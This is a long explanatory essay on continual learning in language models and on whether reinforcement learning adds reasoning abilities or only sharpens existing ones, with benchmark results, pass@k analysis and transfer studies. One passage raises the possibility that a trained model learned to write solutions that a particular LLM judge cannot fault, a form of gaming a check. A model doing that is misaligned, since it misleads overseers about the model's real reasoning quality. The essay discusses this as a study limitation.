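Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, defines the goal in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) as learning that needs few examples, happens as experience arrives, and stays stable over a long time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from a team that includes researchers at University College London, gives a general formula for one step of it:

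$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *s* for information the system stores outside them (notes, files, saved procedures), *e* for the latest experience, and *U* for the method that turns that experience into changes to *θ* or *s*. An agent with fixed weights can change only *s*.

Changing the weights is risky because a network's knowledge is spread across all of them. Adjusting them to teach the network something new also disturbs what it learned earlier, and the loss can be sudden and severe. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first demonstrated it in small networks in 1989, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is still a problem in large language models, with some evidence that bigger ones forget more. People forget too, but gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus, which has no equivalent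 in a language model, stores new memories quickly in patterns of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

Several methods partly prevent a model from losing old skills as it learns new ones. Developers can mix old training material with the new, which works but makes every update more expensive. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains another method, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017), which slows changes to the weights that earlier skills depend on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular commercial method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer likens these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but not produce a motorcycle manual.

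Google's Titans design, from 2024, tries to build the division of labour into the model by putting a small memory module beside a frozen core. The module updates its own weights when it meets surprising input. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network change at different speeds. A prototype beat a standard transformer on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

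Even a model that never forgot would have to learn from much less data than current models need. Asawa considers this inefficiency a more basic problem than forgetting, and it is what makes replayable tasks so important in training. In practice, every change to the weights also calls for a new round of evaluation and safety testing, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out. If users' feedback altered the weights directly, malicious users could teach the model to misbehave.

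Giving each customer a separate set of weights would also be expensive. Patel (2026) estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when it serves more than 2,400 conversations at once from the same weights. A personal version serving a single conversation might run at less than a hundredth of that efficiency. A large employer could spread the cost across thousands of agents, so models that learn through their weights may reach big companies first.

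### Six months in a context window

Optimists answer instead that a model could learn on the job without changes to its weights. People often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth the salary. If a model could fit six months of experience into its context window and learn from it, it could become competent without further training. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay presents this argument fairly before criticizing it.

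In six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours, a worker who took in words at the pace of ordinary speech, about 150 a minute, would take in nine million words, or about 12 million tokens. Transformer puts the longest available context windows at one to two million tokens. The 12 million figure leaves out everything the worker sees, but it also includes much that isn't worth keeping. It is not absurd to hope for a window ten times longer.

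Patel objects to how a context window stores information more than to its length. The model's KV cache holds intermediate results for every token it has read, so it grows with the text. People compress their experience of a job instead of remembering it word for word, and Patel argues that this helps them generalize. Amodei told him that performance may also fall at lengths the model never trained on. The model also loses whatever it learned in a session when the session ends.

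Notes and files fix the last of these problems, since the next session can read them. Writing them also forces the model to compress what it has learned. Patel replies with an analogy he has used since 2025. A student tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes, fails, and adds to them. Patel doubts that any amount of notes would let a later student play well on the first try.

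The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing the instrument is a physical skill that nobody acquires by reading. Much of what a new employee learns is easier to write down, such as which client hates phone calls or which spreadsheet is out of date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that memory features, LoRA and occasional retraining can probably handle that kind of preference, though they wouldn't allow radical changes. Identifying macrophages on slides falls between these two cases. A few dozen labelled slides in the context window might convey what to look for, even if written advice doesn't.

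Lambert's 2025 essay treated learning on the job as awaiting a scientific breakthrough, but he has also dismissed the subject as a distraction. Transformer quotes him saying that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

### What experiments found in 2026

To measure learning, an experimenter has to separate it from ability. A stronger model will do better on the twentieth problem in a series even if it has learned nothing from the first nineteen. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every problem. The normalized gain is the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

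$$g = \frac{r_{\text{experience}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar sales-review database with obscure table names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and makes some of that knowledge wrong.

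The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. Special memory systems mostly did worse, and the most expensive gained 8.6% at about twice the cost. Agents drew conclusions early and tended not to revise them. According to Asawa, even when agents were told outright that the database had migrated, they had trouble allowing for the possibility that what they had learned about it might be out of date. In a task about patient survival across medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing.

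These results give some support to the context-window camp, because keeping experience as text helped, and the simplest way of keeping it worked best. But each task had only 12 to 120 problems, which probably favours keeping everything. Six months of work would force a system to choose what to discard, which the memory systems did badly. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights.

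The models in the study also date between December 2025 and April 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, managing its own memory, outperformed its Opus and Sonnet models on the same benchmark. Asawa welcomed this, though by his own argument a better score could reflect a better model. Another Anthropic result is stronger evidence because it compares improvements. According to Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, giving Fable 5 a set of files to write in improved its performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved a comparison model's. If that holds for office work, developers can train models to keep better notes, as the optimists expect.

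*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five linked assignments, such as maintaining a chip design through an upgrade review, bug diagnosis, repair, security sign-off and a notice to customers. To reach the next assignment, an agent must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even though it could revise a failed attempt once after feedback.

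Those percentages don't establish whether Opus 5 learned on the job. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached. It would finish 0.75⁵, or 23.7%, of the five-assignment series and pass 45.8% of all assignments, close to Opus 5's results. But Opus 5's pass rate varied from level to level, and the assignments were designed to get harder, so it may well have learned something. The experimenters acknowledge that to find out, they would have to repeat the test with the memory wiped between series.

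Other researchers have begun to update a model's weights using its experience. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), a model extracts lessons from its past sessions, and further training then teaches it to behave as if those lessons were still in its context. Performance rose over successive rounds for models of several sizes. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that collects an agent's attempts during use, trains on them in the background and loads the new weights while the agent keeps running. The service learns from one attempt at each situation, which matters because workers can seldom retry exactly the same situation.

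Neither benchmark shows whether an agent would be better at the same job after six weeks than after one. Opus 5 took 59 hours to work through all 120 series, and Asawa and colleagues concede that their sequences are shorter than the longest deployments users may care about.

### Researchers who expect a new method, and two who don't

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarizes his position as being that no amount of scaling will let them learn on the job, and that an architecture that could would not need a separate training phase. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because all learning in animals and people is continual.

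He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it must keep correcting. If they are right, no set of training environments could be large enough to replace learning on the job, however much a company spent on it. Sutton says language models account for about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with his group's methods.

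Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed design, in which every component learns all the time. The system also learns a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far that weight moves in an update. In principle, this would let some weights stay fixed while others adapt. But most experiments on continual learning have used models far smaller than any commercial one, and Sutton's confidence goes well beyond what they have shown.

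Jerry Tworek, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models and left to work on this problem, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that a model has no very good way to update what it knows after a failure. Reasoning training has the same weakness when every attempt at a problem fails. Tworek would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck. Models that improve by reading their own notes have made some progress towards this within a task, but they don't yet store the lesson in their weights.

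Anthropic's leaders were more hopeful. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The public results of 2026 don't support Douglas's prediction. In June the best published score on Asawa's benchmark was a quarter of the possible gain. In August Patel was still writing about continual learning as something that had yet to work. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, also from 2026, describes the current practice as storing text files and inserting them into the context, sometimes so clumsily that Claude's memory might connect a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. However, Douglas never defined "satisfying", and the companies may have methods they haven't released. Users did get models that keep better notes, which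 is closer to the partial progress Patel expected than to a solution.

### Predictions to test against the evidence

Popular arguments about revenue and adoption can't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain fast revenue growth and slow adoption. Patel thinks AI companies could be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, so fast-growing revenue would not refute him. Optimists can attribute slow adoption to the time companies take to absorb any new technology. Patel calls this an excuse, since companies take on new employees constantly and a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. He may underestimate the legal and security obstacles, but he is right that a system that needed no special preparation would spread faster than one that did.

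A more distinctive sign of learning on the job would be that companies found it harder to switch models. At present, a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Patel expects that if models accumulated months of useful experience with an employer, switching would feel like replacing an experienced employee with an intern.

Patel admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. He changed his mind because the model turned out not to do so, and that is reasonable. But a view is hard to test if its supporters can always add another missing ability, so the table sets out each side's predictions in advance. It gives the strong form of each view, and many researchers hold something in between.

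| Kind of evidence | If more of the same training is enough | If the method is a dead end | Shared prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added abilities | Trained models solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries | Training mainly makes models reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally | Large gains on the first attempt at trained tasks |
| Transfer | Skill spreads to work that nobody built an environment for, including work that is hard to check | Gains fade as the work becomes less like the training, and each new field needs its own environments | Some transfer between similar tasks |
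| Returns to compute | Gains continue with more RL compute until models can do whole jobs | Gains level off, or become unaffordable, before that point | Each further gain costs more compute than the last |
| Benchmarks and paid work | The gap closes as models improve, without special training for each job | Benchmark scores keep rising while results on real projects lag behind | Benchmarks run ahead of paid work at first |
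| Use in companies | Employers hand over whole jobs, and supervision per unit of work keeps falling | Employers hand over tasks, while people still supply the background and check the results | Wide use, rising revenue, and programming in the lead |

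## Experiments on whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reasoning training rewards a model only for solutions it has written itself, so it isn't obvious that the training can teach it anything new. The sharpening hypothesis is that the base model can already solve, at least occasionally, every problem the trained model solves, and training only raises the success rate. The new-ability hypothesis is that training also lets the model solve problems the base model would practically never solve. If training only sharpens, the abilities a model gains from text prediction limit how far RL can take it toward doing all human work, and more RL compute stops helping once the model reaches that limit.

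### Measuring what a model can solve

Experimenters test the two hypotheses by having the base model and the trained model attempt the same problems many times and comparing pass@k. They could draw exactly *k* attempts at each problem and see whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They usually draw a larger number, *n*, count the correct attempts, *c*, and calculate the probability that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* would include a correct one:

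$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking only wrong attempts. If one of four attempts is correct and *k* is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Experimenters then average over all the problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeats of the experiment. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the true pass@*k* for that problem is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

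Which of two models has the higher pass@k can depend on *k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both ($1 - 0.98^{256}$ is 99%), while the trained model scores 50%. The base model's score overtakes the trained model's at 35 attempts. Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt, but the model can no longer solve one of the problems.

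### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in almost every comparison they made. They tested openly available models before and after reasoning training on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The mathematics models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. For some tests, including the 2024 AIME, they allowed up to 1,024 attempts.

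The trained models rarely solved problems that the base model never solved. A base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved, both on the problems it practised and on new ones from the same collection:

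| Training steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's first-attempt score kept rising on the problems it practised but rose only about three points on new ones. Meanwhile, its score with 256 attempts fell on both.

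Another check measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. If training had taught the model an unfamiliar way of reasoning, that probability should be low. It was about the same as for the base model's own more typical solutions, but the check covered only two problems.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can give a model new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied doesn't. They suggest this is because there are too many possible texts to explore. Most texts unlike the base model's usual output are nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps strengthening solutions close to the old ones.

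Yue and colleagues received a best-paper runner-up award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and most replies since then have started from it. Their results are slightly more mixed than their conclusion. One of the six training algorithms they compared, Reinforce++, finished above the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, though by less than a percentage point. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did somewhat better at large *k* but still scored below the base model. They left open whether training on a much larger scale would reverse the result.

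### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's high score at large *k* might partly reflect lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the crossing. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also removed the problems that a model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

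Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, addressed guessing on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and had another language model check each attempt's reasoning several times. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up when only answers counted, as in the earlier study, but when the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized those solutions.

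The advantage didn't appear on every test. On two easier ones, the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, probably because its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and one solution in five is sound. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. Sound solutions receive 0.9 on average and unsound ones 0.1, so a typical training step makes sound reasoning more probable, even though some unsound solutions are rewarded too. The calculation assumes that the base model's sound reasoning already tends to produce right answers, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement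 on new problems. Some errors also remain after much training. Late in training, on practice problems that the model almost always answered correctly, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers in the median case.

The main weakness of this study is the judge. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its decisions by hand and agreed with them, but they acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write solutions in which this particular judge finds no errors. Another of their tests doesn't rely on the judge. They trained copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of the training, and copies trained on solutions from later stages did better on new contest problems at the first attempt. The later solutions were evidently better teaching material, which is good evidence that reasoning improved. However, sharpening could also produce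 this result by making the base model's best solutions common.

Their programming results are harder to reconcile with strict sharpening, because scoring them requires no judge. AceReason-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept its lead over the model it started from at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of a standard programming test. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1, also led at large *k*, and its lead came entirely from medium and hard problems. Both started from a model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One of the programming models for which Yue and colleagues reported the opposite result did too, so the starting point alone can't explain the disagreement. Differences in how the developers trained the models probably matter a good deal.

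### Longer training and harder problems

Most of the models in this debate are small, and many received little training. The run in the table above used roughly 460,000 attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model trained in that run had 7 billion parameters, while large models of the time had perhaps two trillion. Findings about such small models may not apply to the leading companies' products.

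NVIDIA's researchers suspected that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly for them to explore properly, and on too narrow a range of problems. Their method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL, 2025), adds many more training steps. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team detected new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss at large *k*. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says ProRL expanded what the models could solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts, which fits the small improvement Yue and colleagues got from doing the same.

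*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related NVIDIA paper, reports large gains from prolonged training for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, including an average of 15.7% in mathematics. These gains were measured on the first attempt, so they don't show whether the model acquired new abilities. The paper also notes that the starting model did badly even at simple arithmetic, partly because of formatting, which was easy to learn. Some apparent new abilities may just be the model learning to present answers in the form the checker accepts.

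Longer training still gives the model nothing to learn from on problems it always fails, and it would have to master those problems to get past its present limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by adding a few solutions from a teacher. They give the model 256 attempts at each practice problem and sort the problems by how soon it first succeeds. They then pick ten problems that the model barely solves and ten that it just fails to solve, and train it to imitate the teacher's solutions to those twenty. After that, they run ordinary reasoning training on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's new level. They repeat the whole cycle three times.

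The new procedure raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while reasoning training without the extra steps lowered it by half a point. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the new procedure turned 226 of these into successes. Both sides agree that imitating a teacher can add abilities, so the gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. But twenty worked solutions per round is very little teaching, and it seems to have enabled the model to practise alone on more problems.

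I would be a mistake to lean heavily on the exact numbers.

The starting scores look too low. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues relied on to judge contest solutions, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME at the first attempt. The test settings probably lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers, and some of the gain may come from learning to work within those settings. The paper's counts and percentages also disagree in places. For one Qwen model, it reports 86 unsolved problems, but its percentages imply 53.

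### Long solutions from short steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four mathematical systems of symbols with their own rules to avoid both guessing and memorization. In one system, letters stand for digits in base 7, so "forward ad" means 3 steps forward and "back ef" means 33 steps back. Combining them gives "back ec", or 30 steps back. They trained six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

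Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. No model had practised a problem with more than one operation.

The explanation is that the success rates of the steps multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and a problem takes five steps, it solves the problem $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time and will usually fail 128 times in a row. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but it predicted the real results fairly well. The correlation between the product of the step success rates and success on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

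Wang and colleagues present this as evidence for new abilities, and by their definition it is. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues, who allowed that many attempts on some tests, would probably have counted the problem as one the base model could already solve. The two papers disagree more about how many failures make a problem unsolvable than about what training does. Training can give a model a new ability to solve long problems by making it more reliable at short steps it could already do.

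The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models lost little. Training maximizes the average reward, so a model can lose a few skills if it gains more elsewhere. The same trade-off occurs in the two-problem example, and Wang and colleagues use it to explain why trained models fall behind at large *k*.

### A few decisive choices

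In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) examined where in a solution the gain from training arises. On 120 AIME problems, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's first-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the untrained base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain.

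Some of the effective changes were trivial. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Later choices contributed more, and no simple rule could replace them. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before rechecking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined types of places, its success rate fell from 10% to 4.5%. The benefit apparently comes from making the right change at the right moment. Most of the changes in successful solutions were ordinary words rather than signs of reflection.

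The mixed system also did best with many attempts (the figures are percentages of problems solved, from a separate run):

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with the trained model's choices inserted | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, in which the trained model's lead is gone at 256 attempts. The third row suggests that the gain doesn't have to come with a loss of variety. The third row's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

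Zhang and colleagues also tested literal sharpening, using a sampling method that makes the base model's probable solutions even more probable without any training. On an easier test, this raised the success rate from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. It gave no consistent benefit on the AIME, though the method also worked poorly on long solutions. So training changes some of the base model's preferences, at a small number of important points, rather than only strengthening them. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

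### When a rare success counts as an ability

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random characters would eventually write a correct proof. A useful definition of ability therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and the choice of limit is partly arbitrary. These experiments also cannot show that an ability is completely absent. If a model fails 128 times in a row, a standard statistical rule puts its success rate at no more than about 2.3%, and 1,024 failures lower that bound only to about 0.3%.

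Even a rare success shows that the model has the necessary knowledge, if the reasoning behind it is sound. But an employer needs the right answer without having to pick it out of a thousand. A reliable checker can pick it out, though the model still has to make the thousand attempts. Without a checker, somebody has to read them all, which would take longer than doing the task. In most jobs, an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is useless until training makes it dependable.

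Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A worker who gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, and never notices a mistake, finishes the task correctly 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 61%. Real workers and agents catch some of their errors, so the true difference is smaller, though still large. Sharpening could therefore turn a model that is useless for a week-long project into one that can complete it, without adding any ability that a test of short problems would detect.

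The sharpening hypothesis implies that this training can't supply what the base model lacks altogether, such as knowledge that never appeared in its training text. Sharpening can also hurt research, where one unusual idea may be worth more than many dependable answers. But repeated rounds of training may get past the limit on a single round. Since imitation can pass on new patterns of reasoning, a company can use one model to search for rare solutions and train the next on what it finds, so that the next model would start out more capable.

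### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading companies' models, because the companies don't release the base versions. They can see the finished models' results, which in 2026 included proofs that no human had found.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof combined known techniques in a new way. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the model used tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but that mathematicians had considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry. The mathematician Thomas Bloom credits the model with great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Will Sawin of Princeton says the crucial step was to keep the scale fixed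 and move to ever richer number systems, and that it wasn't obvious to any human that this would work.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximation that a standard technique gives is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had long worked towards a proof of the conjecture, and she told him that OpenAI's proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". He also reports that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs when they were released.

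Lucky guessing can't explain these results, because each required a complete argument, unlike a contest question with a short answer. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier set of research problems. If strict sharpening held for these models too, their base versions should be able to prove the Unique Games Conjecture within about a thousand attempts. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they can, but that is very hard to believe.

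A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true, because the models didn't write these proofs in a single attempt. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, and built on earlier human research. A less authoritative account, noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. In a search of that size, each message need only contain something that the base model might occasionally have written. The agents can keep what works and build on it, and may reach a result that the base model would never produce in a single attempt. The same process occurs on a tiny scale in the five-step problems of Wang and colleagues.

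The success rate also can't be determined from the published proofs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, when OpenAI announced the solutions in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result while rumours of the AI proof circulated.

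To separate the effects of training and search, a company would have to give an untrained base model the same tools, checker and 88 hours. The base model would probably make little progress, because a long search needs steps reliable enough to build on, and training provides that reliability even if the sharpening hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is therefore a weak argument for calling the method a dead end, at least in mathematics, where agents can check their work in Lean.

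## Experiments on whether skill carries over to untrained and hard-to-check work

Most of the experiments on added abilities train and test a model on the same kind of problem. The case for a general worker also depends on transfer, or improvement on kinds of tasks the model wasn't trained on.

Skill can transfer from one subject to another (such as from mathematics to medicine), from short tasks to long ones, or from work with a checkable answer to work that somebody has to judge. A model could manage one of these without the others. It might reason well about both mathematics and medicine but lose track of a two-week project, or finish the project but misread what the client wanted.

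### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a Qwen base model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems alone, rewarding correct answers. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. They then tested every version on mathematics, on other reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and a healthcare exam), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. These are the average scores, in percent, with the imitation copy that did better in mathematics:

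| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reasoning training | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The model lost much of its general competence when trained by imitation but not when trained on reasoning, which matters to a company that wants one model for everything. The 21-point gain in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of it comes from a single planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and the reasoning-trained model 65.4%. The copies trained by imitation scored slightly higher than the reasoning-trained model on that test, so the base model may have failed only to give its answers in a usable form. On the remaining tests, the gains were 15 points in science,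 11 in programming and less than 3 on the healthcare exam.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran the comparison in every direction. They trained copies of a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, then tested each copy on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
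|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice in any field improved mathematics, but the model became much better at logic or puzzles only when it practised that same field. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had read a great deal of mathematics and very few such puzzles. If so, the table fits the sharpening hypothesis, because almost any reasoning training would bring out ability the model had already gained from text prediction, while a field it barely knew would need its own practice.

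Even the transfer to mathematics may be smaller than it appears. The untrained model scored about 40% on the mathematics test, and the best trained copy scored 66.3%. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 71.6% on the same test under different settings. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet the untrained model scored about 10% and the copy trained on mathematics only 19.6%. Much of this apparent transfer probably comes from the model learning to finish its answer and present it in a form the test accepts.

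Other experiments give conflicting results about which fields help which. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each trained model and finds improvement over the base model in nine of twelve pairs of fields. Training on mathematics helped every other field, but mathematics did not benefit from training on any of them, and training on database queries lowered its score by 4 points. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which mathematics training raised logic-puzzle scores by 13% and lowered coding scores by 3%. Yin and colleagues, however, found that mathematics training raised scores on a basic coding test by 24 points.

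Training a model on several fields at once seems to work better than training it on them one after another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, it lost a third of its science score. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic in one run, the logic score reached 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for logic alone. That is mildly encouraging for companies that train on thousands of environments together. Results from games are less encouraging. In *Gym-V* (2026), a study of tasks with images, little skill carried over between games that take many turns. Training on one game sometimes hurt performance in another, because the model could bring over a default strategy that was wrong for the new game.

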